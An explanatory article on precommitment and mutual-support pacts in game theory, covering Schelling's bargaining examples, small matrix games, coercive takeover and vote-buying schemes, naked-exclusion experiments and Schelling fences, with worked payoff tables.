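# Precommitment and mutual support in multi-party bargaining

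## What a commitment is and what it changes

In game theory, a commitment, or precommitment, is a step that a party takes in advance to remove one of its later options, or to make that option so unattractive that it will no longer choose it. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose too, and commitments matter there because a party that has visibly fixed its own conduct changes what is best for everyone else. They matter a good deal to groups whose members would all gain by standing firm together but cannot rely on each other to do it.

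The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described such a group in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. One man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty people. If they all rush him, they will overpower him, but he may kill up to six of them. Each would rather somebody else went first, and the gunman can announce that he will shoot whoever moves first. If nobody does, he robs all twenty. They could beat him without losing anyone if they could visibly bind themselves to rush him unless he gave up, and also bind themselves not to execute him once they had him.

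Game theorists call the parties players and write a player's payoff as a number, which is higher for outcomes the player likes better. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only his own choice. Twenty people handing over their wallets to a gunman is a Nash equilibrium, since a person who rushes him alone gets shot. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for every player. A choice is dominant if it is the player's best one whatever the others do.

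### Gaining by giving up options

Much of the game theory of the 1950s assumed that agreements were binding and focused on what each coalition could secure for itself. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with turning the field towards the question of how people manage to bind themselves at all. Schelling had the idea as a graduate student and, by his own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, saw it at work continually during the five years he then spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

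Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, started with a buyer and a seller who both prefer a sale to no sale at any price within some range. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it, so the logic of the situation doesn't determine a price. In Schelling's words, "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" can settle it.

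His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants it for $16,000, and the seller knows that he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. He would therefore walk away, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it. A forfeit of only $1,000 would leave him willing to pay up to $19,000, and the seller could work that out.

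Unlike a mere announcement that he will not go above $16,000, the bet changes what the buyer will want to do when the seller refuses. This is the difference between a commitment and a stated intention. Schelling pointed out that the bet is not foolproof. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A contract of this kind often just moves the haggling to somebody else, in the hope that he will be harder to reach.

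Schelling supported the theory with cases rather than measurements. For instance, union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted a low offer. He admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. The cases make the logic plausible, but we can't learn from them how often such tactics decide real bargains.

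### Threats, warnings and promises

An ordinary commitment fixes what a party will do, while a threat fixes how it will react to what another party does. In Schelling's definition, a party makes a threat when it declares that it will respond to a certain act in a way it would plainly prefer to avoid when the time came. If the party would want to respond that way, he called the declaration a warning. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because he would want to call them. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot.

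A threat needs a real or apparent commitment to carry it out, but it need not hurt the target more than the person making it. Schelling imagined a man who threatens to blow his brains out over a companion's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets it depends on whether the companion knows the man has left himself no choice. The same would be true if he had only threatened to throw his eggs.

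Schelling defines a promise as a commitment controlled by the other party, who can enforce it or release the promiser from it. He wasn't fully satisfied with that definition, and he ended by treating threats and promises as two sides of one tactic, since a rule for reacting to someone usually contains both. He observed that governments cannot flush out spies by vowing relentless pursuit unless they also offer immunity to those who come forward. The twenty captives are in the same position, because a gunman who expects to hang if he surrenders has no reason to surrender. Sometimes a promise from one side is enough by itself, as when the witness to a crime wants to be able to promise silence to a criminal who would otherwise kill him.

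### Commitment in three small games

The effect of a commitment depends on the game. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row, and the second is that of the player who picks the column.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest of the three. In the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), two soldiers man mortars in a mountain pass as the enemy advances. If both stay, they stop the enemy but almost surely get hurt. If both run, the enemy captures them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies.

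| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fleeing is dominant, since a soldier who flees gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays, and 1 instead of 0 if the other flees. Both soldiers therefore flee and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by staying. This is a simple case of defection, in which each takes the option that is better for himself at the other's expense.

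Suppose the first soldier chains himself to his mortar. The second still gets 2 for staying and 3 for fleeing, so he flees. The chained man gets 0, which is worse than if he had not committed. An unconditional commitment to cooperate invites exploitation. The survey *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains why a conditional commitment does better. If the first soldier can bind himself to stay if and only if the second stays, the second gets 2 for staying and 1 for fleeing, so he stays.

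Timing matters because a rule for reacting needs something to react to. Schelling noted that one binding promise is enough when the other player moves first, but that both players must be able to promise if they move at the same time. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study the simultaneous case by letting players submit rules instead of actions, such as "I go if you go". The players might give these rules to a trusted third party, or write them as programs that read each other's code. Bastianello and Ismail assume that if the rules don't settle on one outcome, the players get the worst payoff in the game. They prove that two players can then sustain any outcome that gives each at least as much as he could guarantee himself alone. Both soldiers staying meets this condition, but so does both fleeing, which gives them 1 each, so conditional rules make cooperation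 stable but don't guarantee it.

Chicken is the game of two drivers heading for each other on a narrow road, each hoping the other will give way. Myerson gives a close relative in which two people can each claim an asset that lies between them. The asset is worth 99 and a fight costs each of them 1. (In ordinary Chicken a player who gives way does a little better if the other gives way too. Here he gets nothing in either case.)

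| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

Neither choice is dominant. There are two equilibria in which one player claims and the other defers, and a third in which each claims at random with probability 99/100. In the third, they fight about 98 times in 100, and each has an expected gain of zero. An unconditional commitment is powerful here. If one player visibly binds himself to claim, the other gets −1 by claiming and 0 by deferring, so he defers. Schelling's driver does the same when he speeds up until he can no longer stop and makes sure the oncoming driver knows it. The first driver to commit wins, but if both commit at once, they crash.

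People also solve this game without binding anyone. If both players share an idea of who the rightful owner is, each expects the owner to claim and does best by acting accordingly. That outcome is a focal point, or Schelling point, which is Schelling's term for an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. Myerson uses the idea to explain how selfish people can respect property.

The stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, involves less conflict. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though each can catch a hare alone. In Myerson's version, two people decide how to approach each other.

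| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to be friendly, and also for both to be aggressive. Nobody has a reason to exploit a friendly partner, because doing so yields 40 and being friendly yields 50. But a player who is friendly alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a player should be friendly if he thinks the chance that the other will be is above two thirds. Myerson imagines two islands with this same game, one where people expect friendliness and one where they expect aggression. The second stays poor, and an islander there who is friendly cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0. For the second island to escape this, everyone's expectations have to change, and Myerson thinks that this takes some accepted leader.

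So belief in the others is enough here, and no binding is needed. Schelling made a related point that once two accomplices have settled on an alibi, neither wants to tell a different story. He suggested that people who cannot enforce a deal should try to arrange it so that neither side gains by breaking it, as when partners tear a treasure map in half. Talk has limits even in the stag hunt, because an aggressive player also does better against a friendly partner, getting 40 rather than 20, and so has the same reason to say he will be friendly. When talk isn't enough, even the simplest commitment can still help. If one player visibly gives up the aggressive option, the other's best reply is to be friendly. *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* analyses two players who can discard options over several rounds before they act. In the stag hunt, this leaves only one equilibrium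 outcome, in which both players are friendly.

### Who binds whom, and on what condition

The three games call for commitments that differ in two ways. Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment unilateral if one party can make it alone and multilateral if it takes effect only once several parties consent, as a contract does. They call it unconditional if it fixes an action outright and conditional if it depends on what others do or on some event. They also distinguish "hard" devices, which remove an option, from "soft" ones, which attach a penalty to it. The chained soldier has made a hard, unilateral, unconditional commitment. The house-buyer's bet is soft, because he could still pay $17,000 and lose the bet.

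Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, since they often require only an action that is hard to reverse. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied what they can achieve when players first commit to some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. They help in Chicken and in the stag hunt. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no such commitment leads to mutual cooperation, as Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. But Renou found that the power to commit can lead to efficient results when the same players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times. This is probably because a strategy in a repeated game specifies how to react to earlier moves, so a player who commits to one is in effect making a conditional commitment.

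Dafoe and colleagues think that conditional commitments are much harder to build, probably because they tie a party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour, and that most of those in use are multilateral. The line between the categories isn't sharp. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits by itself to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Once enough have joined, the separate conditional pledges amount to one unconditional joint commitment.

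### More than two parties

In a two-player bargain, each player has one other person to worry about, but each captive has the gunman and nineteen companions. Schelling remarked that the captives cannot make a threat until they have agreed on it among themselves, so the gunman can stop them by threatening to shoot any two who talk. If they can't divide the risk, there may be nobody to go first, and then the gunman has no reason to believe the threat. Schelling's way out was to suppose that fourteen of them are strong enough to push the other six forward. The gunman can see that the rush would succeed, so he surrenders, and even the six gain from having been unable to refuse. Schelling saw mutual defence treaties between strong and weak nations similarly, as a way for the strong to get rid of "an embarrassing freedom of choice."

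With more players, it also becomes less informative to check that nobody would break an agreement alone, which is the usual test of whether it will hold. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, if everyone gets the worst payoff when their conditional rules clash, every possible outcome is an equilibrium, even a terrible one, because any player who departs from the rules alone causes a clash. Since passing the usual test then means very little, they use a stricter one, which an agreement fails if any subgroup could break away together and leave all its members better off.

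The outcome also depends on which of the small games the members are playing with each other. If a captive who expects the rest to rush the gunman would rather join them than hang back, the twenty are in something like a stag hunt, and confidence in one another is enough for them to act. If he would rather let the others take the bullets, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and confidence that the others will rush only makes hanging back more attractive. Before refusing to pay, each captive has to judge whether the other nineteen will rush the gunman, who is trying to judge the same thing.

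## How an outsider can turn a group against itself

A gunman with twenty captives gets his way because each of them is afraid to move first. Another kind of outsider, a manipulator, sets prices, bribes or threats so that each member of a group does best by giving in, even though they would all have done better if they had all refused. This can work even when the members had no quarrel with one another beforehand.

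### The two-tier takeover offer

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Game Theory As A Dark Art* (2012) describes several schemes of this kind, including one adapted from *The Art of Strategy*, a book on game theory. In it, 100 investors each own ten of a company's 1,000 shares, which trade at $100 each. One bidder has $101,000 and will pay $101 a share if it gets every share. A corporate raider also wants the company but has only $98,000. If the investors offer him 500 shares or fewer, he will pay $105 for each. If they offer him more, he will pay $105 each for 500 shares, divided evenly among the sellers, and $90 for each of the rest. He promises to pay on these terms whether or not he gains control, and the investors must all decide at the same time.

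Each investor does best by selling to the raider, whatever she expects the others to do. If she expects him to fail, she can still get $105 a share from him, compared with $101 from the rival. If she expects him to succeed, the rival's offer will be gone, and any share she keeps will be worth only $90. When everyone sells, she gets $105 for five of her shares and $90 for the other five, an average of $97.50, which is still better than $90. Her ten shares might also decide whether he succeeds. If fifty others have sold, hers bring his total to 510 shares, ten of which he buys at $90, so the sellers average about $104.71 a share, which is still more than $101.

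So all hundred investors sell. The raider pays $97,500 and has $500 to spare. Each investor receives $975 for shares that would have brought her $1,010 from the rival. The raider has put the investors in a hundred-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which selling is the dominant strategy but leaves each of them $35 poorer than if they had all refused.

Suppose the investors agree to turn him down and sell to the rival. If the other 99 keep the agreement, an investor who breaks it gains $4 on each of her ten shares. The agreement therefore holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than $40. That is more than the $35 the agreement earns her, but she pays the penalty only if she breaks her word.

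A penalty just above $40 is enough only while she expects the others to hold firm. The table shows what she gains by selling as more of them give way. (The rival wants every share, so its offer lapses once a single investor sells to the raider. After that, a share is worth its market price of $100 if the raider fails.)

| Other investors who sell to the raider | Her average price if she sells | Value of a share if she refuses | Her gain from selling ten shares |
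|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105.00 | $101 | $40 |
| 20 | $105.00 | $100 | $50 |
| 50 | $104.71 | $100 | $47 |
| 51 | $104.42 | $90 | $144 |
| 99 | $97.50 | $90 | $75 |

A shareholder is most tempted to sell when 51 others have sold, because the raider then wins without her and she can only choose between getting part of the $105 payments and keeping shares worth $90 each. With a penalty of $41, everyone refusing is an equilibrium, but so is everyone selling, as in the stag hunt. The penalty would have to be about $145 to make refusing her best choice whatever the others did.

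Readers of the essay attacked its assumptions. One asked why an investor should accept $90 for a share that trades at $100, when she could keep it and collect the dividends. She has reason to worry only if the raider can plunder the company once he controls it, and the law may protect her against that. Another reader pointed out that, if the story's assumptions hold, the raider doesn't need two tiers. He could buy one share for $102, which would defeat the rival's offer, and then get the rest for $90. One reader suggested that the rival could copy the scheme by offering $105.01 for half the shares and $96.99 for the other half, for the same $101,000 total it already planned to pay.

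### Who gets to make promises

The other two stories are about votes. In the first, a plutocrat wants Congress to pass a bill that the voters hate. He announces that if it fails, he will give an enormous sum to whichever party gave the bill the larger share of its votes. Neither party is willing to let the other collect the money, so most members of both vote for the bill, and it passes without him having to pay anything.

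In the second, the five directors of a company vote in order from the newest to the most senior, and a raider controls only the newest. That director proposes a motion whose effects depend on the vote count. If it passes unanimously, all five resign with reasonable compensation. If it passes by four to one, the dissenter leaves with nothing and the others stay. If it passes by three to two, both dissenters leave with nothing, while the three supporters stay and divide the raider's 51% stake among themselves.

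If the vote is tied two to two, the most senior director, who votes last, would vote yes to get the stock. The director who votes just before her foresees this. He knows that the motion will pass if he supports it, and that if he doesn't, he may lose his seat and get nothing in return, so he votes yes too. These two and the raider's man make a majority, and the other two directors can only lose by dissenting. The motion passes unanimously, and the four directors who hate the raider lose their jobs.

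In the first published version of the plutocrat story, every member of Congress voted for the bill. A commenter objected that this is not an equilibrium, because a congressman who expects everyone else to vote yes can vote no without changing the result, and his constituents will like him for it. Alexander accepted this and changed the ending, suggesting that party whips would make 51% of each party vote for the bill. If either party held back votes, the bill would fail and the other party would collect the plutocrat's money. This change works, but it assumes that each party is a single player that can bind its members.

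The same commenter had a more damaging objection to the board story. Once the directors have voted, the raider has no reason to give away his shares, and directors who reason backwards would know it. The story works only because the villain alone can make promises that people believe. Alexander agreed that the stories are parables about one side that can coordinate and keep its commitments, facing another side that can't. He added that the plutocrat could have skipped the clever conditions and told the majority party that he would fund its opponents unless the bill passed.

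The plutocrat's plan would fail if the parties could also commit in advance. A majority party could defeat the bill by binding all its members to vote no. He would then have to pay, so he would have no reason to make the offer. The two parties could even collect his money by agreeing that everyone except one Republican will vote no and that the Republicans will share the donation with the Democrats.

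### Contracts that shut out a rival

Economists have studied a manipulator who needs less power than these villains, a monopolist who asks his customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from anyone else. He needs only courts that will enforce the contracts. From the 1950s, lawyers and economists of the Chicago School argued that nobody could profitably use such contracts just to keep competitors out. Monopoly prices cost customers more than the seller gains, because customers also buy less, so the seller could not afford to compensate them for signing.

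Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) pointed out in *Naked Exclusion* that this argument assumes a competitor will enter the market for a single customer, when a new firm may need a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and the newcomer needs 15, the monopolist only has to sign up 86. A customer who expects that many others to sign knows that no competitor will come whatever she does, so she loses nothing by signing and will do it for a very small payment. If she expects the others to refuse, she should refuse too. Both outcomes can be equilibria. Each customer who signs leaves fewer for the newcomer, which makes high prices more likely for everyone else. Economists call this kind of effect, on people who have no say in the decision, an externality.

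The monopolist can sometimes remove the customers' better equilibrium by approaching them one at a time. In an example from the same paper, he needs 90 of 100 customers, earns 10 from each if no competitor enters, and would have to pay 14 to any customer whose refusal mattered. Paying 90 of them would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 he stands to earn.

But suppose he had already paid 70 customers. He couldn't recover that money, so he would be willing to pay 14 each to another 20, or 280 in all, to secure the 300 he would earn from the last 30. The next ten customers in line know that if they refuse, he will pay the twenty after them to sign and succeed anyway, so they sign for nothing, and so do the rest. Once it is clear that no individual refusal will stop him, he doesn't have to pay the first 70 either. The argument assumes that he can make take-it-or-leave-it offers in public. If customers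 could haggle, those whose signatures were crucial might demand his entire profit.

Rasmusen and colleagues pointed out that moving first gives the monopolist other advantages. He can make sudden offers that expire before customers have time to talk. Customers may also take an offer as a sign that it will succeed, since he would gain nothing by making one that was going to fail. They cited cases in which judges had found exclusionary conduct, such as Alcoa's getting electricity companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers. The economists Segal and Whinston corrected parts of the analysis in 2000. In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the corrections and cautiously restated their conclusion that such contracts normally cost too much to be worthwhile, but can be profitable and harmful under limited conditions.

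A two-buyer version of the game shows how much the seller gains if he can treat buyers differently. In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011), the competitor enters only if both buyers refuse to sign. Each buyer then earns 500 points and the seller earns 50. If at least one buyer signs, the competitor stays out, each buyer earns 165 plus any payment he received for signing, and the seller earns 500 minus his payments. A buyer who could let the competitor in by refusing therefore wants at least 335 to sign, while the seller gains 450, before payments, from keeping the competitor out.

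| How the seller makes his offers | Does exclusion follow in theory? | Total he pays if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both buyers at once | Possibly | 0 to 450 |
| Different offers to both buyers at once | Certainly | 0 to 336 |
| One buyer at a time | Certainly | 0 or 1 |

A seller who must treat the buyers equally cannot force them to sign, because paying each of them 336 points would cost 672. The buyers are in a stag hunt, and they are safe if each trusts the other to refuse. A seller who can treat them differently pays 336 to one and ignores the other, which economists call divide and conquer. If he approaches them one at a time, he doesn't need to pay even that much. The first buyer knows that if he refuses, the seller will make the second an offer too good to turn down, so he may as well sign for 1 point or nothing.

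### Exclusion in the laboratory

Boone and colleagues ran this game with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen in June 2010. Each student kept the role of seller or buyer for twenty rounds, with partners redrawn at random from a group of three sellers and six buyers. The students earned €19 on average. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned a competitor. In one version, 45 students played with equal offers, and in another, 54 played with offers that could differ. The other 99 played versions in which the seller approached one buyer and then the other. These versions differed only in whether the second buyer learned how much the seller had offered the first.

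Sellers who approached the buyers in turn kept the competitor out more often than sellers who made their offers at the same time. The theory predicts this difference only when the simultaneous offers are equal, because a seller who can make different offers at once should also succeed every time. Sellers who approached the buyers in turn also paid substantial sums to keep the competitor out, though in theory they should have paid almost nothing. Boone and colleagues had doubted beforehand that the first buyer would accept a trivial payment, because of experiments with the ultimatum game. In that game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, and people often reject small offers. A similar unwillingness to accept small payments seems to have made sellers pay more here, but it didn't protect the buyers from exclusion.

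In *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment on the same theory, Landeo and Spier (2009) studied the effect of letting buyers send each other non-binding messages. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, communication made exclusion less likely, and sellers responded with more generous terms. When the seller could make different offers, he was more likely to try to divide the buyers, and exclusion was more frequent than under equal offers. Boone and colleagues report that without communication, allowing different offers didn't raise the rate of exclusion in that experiment. So requiring equal offers seems to have helped the buyers only when they could communicate.

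In a working version of the study, Landeo and Spier (2007) found that sellers had less power when their offers were secret. They also found more exclusion when the seller chose the payments than when the experimenters fixed them. This may be because buyers read a seller's offer as a sign that he will succeed, as Rasmusen and colleagues suggested, though other explanations are possible. Landeo and Spier's follow-up experiment, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), added the potential competitor as a fourth player who had no decision to make. Buyers coordinated more often on letting the competitor in when this player could communicate with them. Another experiment by Smith, which Boone and colleagues summarise, kept offers equal and found that exclusion was more likely when the seller needed fewer signatures.

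These experiments support the view that outsiders can exploit buyers' failure to coordinate, and that cheap talk helps when the offers are equal. They are weaker evidence about real markets, where buyers are often firms with lawyers and much more at stake. The few field studies have mixed results. Most cover the beer industry, where one found that exclusive contracts hurt consumers and others found that they helped.

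### Paying only for the decisive vote

Buyers who face equal offers can protect themselves by trusting each other. Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider who wants to influence a vote can sometimes remove this protection at almost no cost.

In his example, three neighbours own a green area that a developer wants to buy for very little and cover with houses. The neighbours will decide by majority vote whether to sell. The sale would cost each of them the equivalent of $10,000, so they would all vote against it if left alone. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal, meaning it decides the result. One neighbour's payoffs are then as follows.

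| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$9,999.99 |

In the middle row, her yes vote causes the sale, but the developer covers her loss and adds a penny. Voting yes is a penny better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The proposal then has one more vote than it needs, so nobody's vote is pivotal and the developer owes three cents. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them, even if the project is worth only a few dollars to the developer.

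The externality is that each yes vote helps impose a loss on the other two neighbours. The developer makes all her offers before the vote, and she can make them in secret, because a voter with a dominant choice doesn't need to know what the others stand to gain. Talking to each other doesn't help the neighbours, because each of them is still a penny better off voting yes. Dal Bó proved that the scheme works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer would have to compensate everybody.

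The scheme works only if the developer can see how each neighbour votes and the neighbours believe that she would pay $10,000 if she had to. Dal Bó assumes that they believe her, an assumption that critics of the board story objected to. His reason is that a large company that deals with one legislature after another might keep its promises to protect its reputation. In the published article, Dal Bó (2007) describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If the developer can pay only for a yes vote as such, or only for a favourable result, the scheme costs much more, because she has to give two of the three neighbours about $10,000 each.

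Secret ballots protect voters because the lobbyist can't tell whose vote was pivotal, so she can't make a bribe depend on it. But public votes have an advantage when the voters answer to somebody else. Suppose three legislators would each lose $10,000 if a bad bill passed, and each also expects to lose something worth *c* dollars, such as her seat, if her constituents see her vote for it. The lobbyist must then pay at least the lesser of 3*c* and 2(10,000 + *c*). With a secret ballot, the constituents see only that the bill passed and vote all three out, so the lobbyist must pay about 2(10,000 + *c*). Secrecy therefore raises the price of bribery when *c* is below $20,000 and doesn't change it above that. Dal Bó used this to explain why citizens vote in secret and legislators usually vote in public, which also lets voters remove corrupt legislators.

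He also suggested that nearly free influence could explain why interest groups seem to get favours worth thousands of times what they spend on politics, though other explanations are possible. In his model, competition from other lobbyists would end free influence unless joining the bidding cost them something.

An outsider can also buy a result at a large discount without special payments for pivotal votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) worked out the cheapest set of bribes that guarantees a result in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. The briber openly offers small sums to many more members than he needs, and each accepts because she expects the proposal to pass without her vote. Requiring a larger majority makes this more expensive, especially if members differ from one another. Larger committees, transparent voting rules and voting in sequence make it cheaper.

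### What the group can do

Talking is the easiest remedy. One reader of Alexander's essay tried to auction a $20 bill to his housemates under rules that usually trap bidders, because losers also have to pay their bids. He sold it for $1 because the others had either drawn lots for the right to bid or agreed to share the profit. Another reader noted that anyone could still have bid $2. But the housemates knew each other and would meet again, which gave them reasons strangers wouldn't have to keep the agreement. A manipulator can also set a deadline too short for the group to talk. And talking works reliably only when members who trust each other want to refuse, as they do in the exclusion game with equal offers but not under pivotal bribes.

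A rule that the outsider must make everyone the same offer prevents him from buying off one member at the expense of the others. Someone outside the group usually has to enforce it and be able to spot side payments. The rule would not stop the developer, who makes all three neighbours an identical offer, or the raider, who offers every investor identical terms. A law requiring the raider to pay one price for every share he was offered would protect the investors better. With $98,000 he could pay at most $98 a share, so an investor who expected the others to hold out for $101 would want to hold out too. The investors would then be in something like a stag hunt, where talking can help.

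A committee can also change its voting rule. Majority rule is cheap to exploit because an outsider doesn't need every member's consent. In another of Alexander's stories, a pirate captain gets his way by buying two of his four mates' votes for $20 each. Dal Bó considered letting the neighbours hold a secret vote, before the main one, on whether to require unanimity. If all three must agree to the change, the developer can block it and win for about $10,000 in total, enough to compensate one neighbour. If two votes are enough, her scheme costs about $20,000, and if any neighbour can demand unanimity alone, it costs the full $30,000. The last version protects the neighbours best, but it gives every member a veto over everything, including projects that would benefit the group.

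A binding pact works even when refusing is not in anyone's individual interest. The neighbours could agree in advance that anyone who votes yes must pay the others. Dal Bó found that contracts like this can make bribery as expensive as the members want, if they have enough money to pay the fines and someone to enforce them. He thinks political parties exist partly to do this for legislators.

The fines also have to be large enough to defeat any offer the developer might make. A fine of two cents would defeat an offer of a penny, but the developer could then offer three cents. The investors have the same problem. For the same $97,500, the raider could offer $115 for the first 500 shares and $80 for the rest. An investor who broke the pact while the others kept it would then gain $140, so a penalty of $41 would no longer deter her. Investors who set the penalty before the raider makes his offer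 have to guess how far apart his two prices will be.

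## Joint resistance to a common threat

The raider and the developer each had to offer something to the members of a group. A party that can harm the members one at a time may not have to offer anything, as long as the members it hasn't harmed yet care little about its current victim.

Alexander imagined a case like this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. A country has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. The government proposes to ban the Taoists. The Zoroastrians have never liked the Taoists, so they go along with it, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains.

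Suppose believers drop out of politics once the government has banned their religion. The religious side begins with 51 votes to the atheists' 49. Its count falls to 50 after the Taoists are banned, 49 after the Sikhs, and 48 after the Jains. From then on the atheists can ban any remaining religion, even if all the believers still in politics vote against them. The religions could have stopped this earlier by voting together, but that would have meant protecting people they disliked from a loss they didn't share.

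Foresight would save most of the religions, but only at the last moment. Suppose a tied vote leaves the law as it is. When 49 religions remain, each can see that if one more is banned, the rest will be too, so they all vote against the next ban and it fails. But religions that expect the bans to stop there have no selfish reason to save the Taoists or the Sikhs. Every remaining religion must then turn up for every vote, and a single miscount or absence is enough to get them all banned.

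### A line that everyone defends

Alexander's answer is that all 51 religions should have agreed at the start to defend each other's right to exist. In such a mutual-support pact, each member binds itself to help resist harm to any other. Military alliances work on the same principle when they treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Fifty-one religions could send delegates to a congress and sign such a pact. A real population has far too many people and opinions for that, so Alexander thought people have to rely on focal points. If they only defend those who deserve it, they first have to agree on who does, and everyone has a different list. A rule of defending everybody is easier to find and remember. Once they give up one unpopular group, nobody can be sure which group the others will defend next, or whether they will defend any. He used the term "Schelling fence" for a focal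 point that people commit themselves to defend.

He also gave an example with only one person. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi would take five and give the money to charity. But after five pills he would mind violence a little less, so he would accept another five, and he would eventually become a murderer. He can safely take the first five if he hands his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The possessions are a bond, something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its commitment.

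Gandhi loses the will to stop, and the religions lose the votes they need to do so. Each step changes who will decide about the next one, so judging the steps separately is a mistake. Alexander considered slippery-slope arguments legitimate whenever a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies.

He added that a line with exceptions can also hold. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he saw no sign that people there minded. Either tradition had turned the exception into a new focal point, or the case was so obvious that nobody else felt threatened by it. He also mentioned the exception to free speech for shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. A reader pointed out that this example comes from a First World War judgment in which the US Supreme Court upheld an activist's imprisonment for distributing pamphlets against conscription. American courts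 have since adopted a narrower test. An exception that sounds obvious can therefore be applied broadly before its limits are settled, and people who rely on one need to know in advance roughly what it covers.

### How many have to resist

A member gives up almost nothing by voting against a ban, but usually gives up more by resisting a threat. Suppose five members face a common threat and can stop it if at least three resist. Resisting lowers a member's payoff by 2, while success raises the payoff of all five by 10 each, including those who did not resist.

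It is an equilibrium for nobody to resist, since a member who resists alone loses 2 and achieves nothing. It is also an equilibrium for exactly three to resist. Each of the three then gets 8, and would get 0 if she dropped out, because the resistance would fail. The other two get 10 and would get only 8 by joining in. If four or five resisted, any one of them could save 2 by staying at home. (In other equilibria the members decide at random.)

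When exactly three parties resist, all three are pivotal, so they don't need to bind themselves. But they need to know who the three are, and everyone would rather be one of the two who don't resist. If the group can't settle this, it may end up with nobody resisting.

A pact of exactly three is also fragile, because it fails if any one member's effort fails. Suppose each resister's effort fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and she loses the 2 either way. A larger pact is then more likely to succeed, but each member's effort is less likely to decide the outcome.

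| Members who resist | Chance of success | How much of that chance depends on one member | Her gain from resisting, after the cost | Total gain of all five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 72.9 points | 5.29 | 30.45 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 21.9 points | 0.19 | 39.39 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 4.4 points | −1.56 | 39.57 |

A pact of three succeeds only if all three efforts work, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. A member who pulled out would save 2 but lose a 72.9% chance of getting 10, so each member would choose to stay without pressure. A fourth member would also just about want to join without pressure.

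A pact of five succeeds 99.1% of the time because it can survive two failures. But a member's effort can change the outcome only if exactly two of the other four efforts work, which has about a 5% chance. Since her own effort may also fail, resisting raises the chance of success by 4.4 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.44 to her, but resisting costs her 2, so she would gain 1.56 by defecting. The pact therefore holds only if each member would forfeit a bond of more than about 1.56 for defecting.

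The same reasoning gives a general condition for when binding beats defection. Let *c* be the cost of resisting, *b* the value of success to each of *n* members, and *q* the amount that one member's resistance adds to the chance of success. A member will resist without a bond if *qb* is greater than *c*, and the group gains from her resistance if *nqb* is greater than *c*. Binding is useful when *c* lies between *qb* and *nqb*, and the bond has to be larger than *c* − *qb*. For the fifth member, *qb* is 0.44 and *nqb* is 2.19, so the cost of 2 is within the range, but binding her adds only 0.19 to the group's total gain.

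The fifth member's resistance adds much more if the members are less reliable. If each effort fails with probability 0.3, four resisters succeed 65% of the time and five succeed 84% of the time. The fifth member then adds 7.26 to the group's total gain after her cost, and a smaller bond of 0.15 is enough to make her resist.

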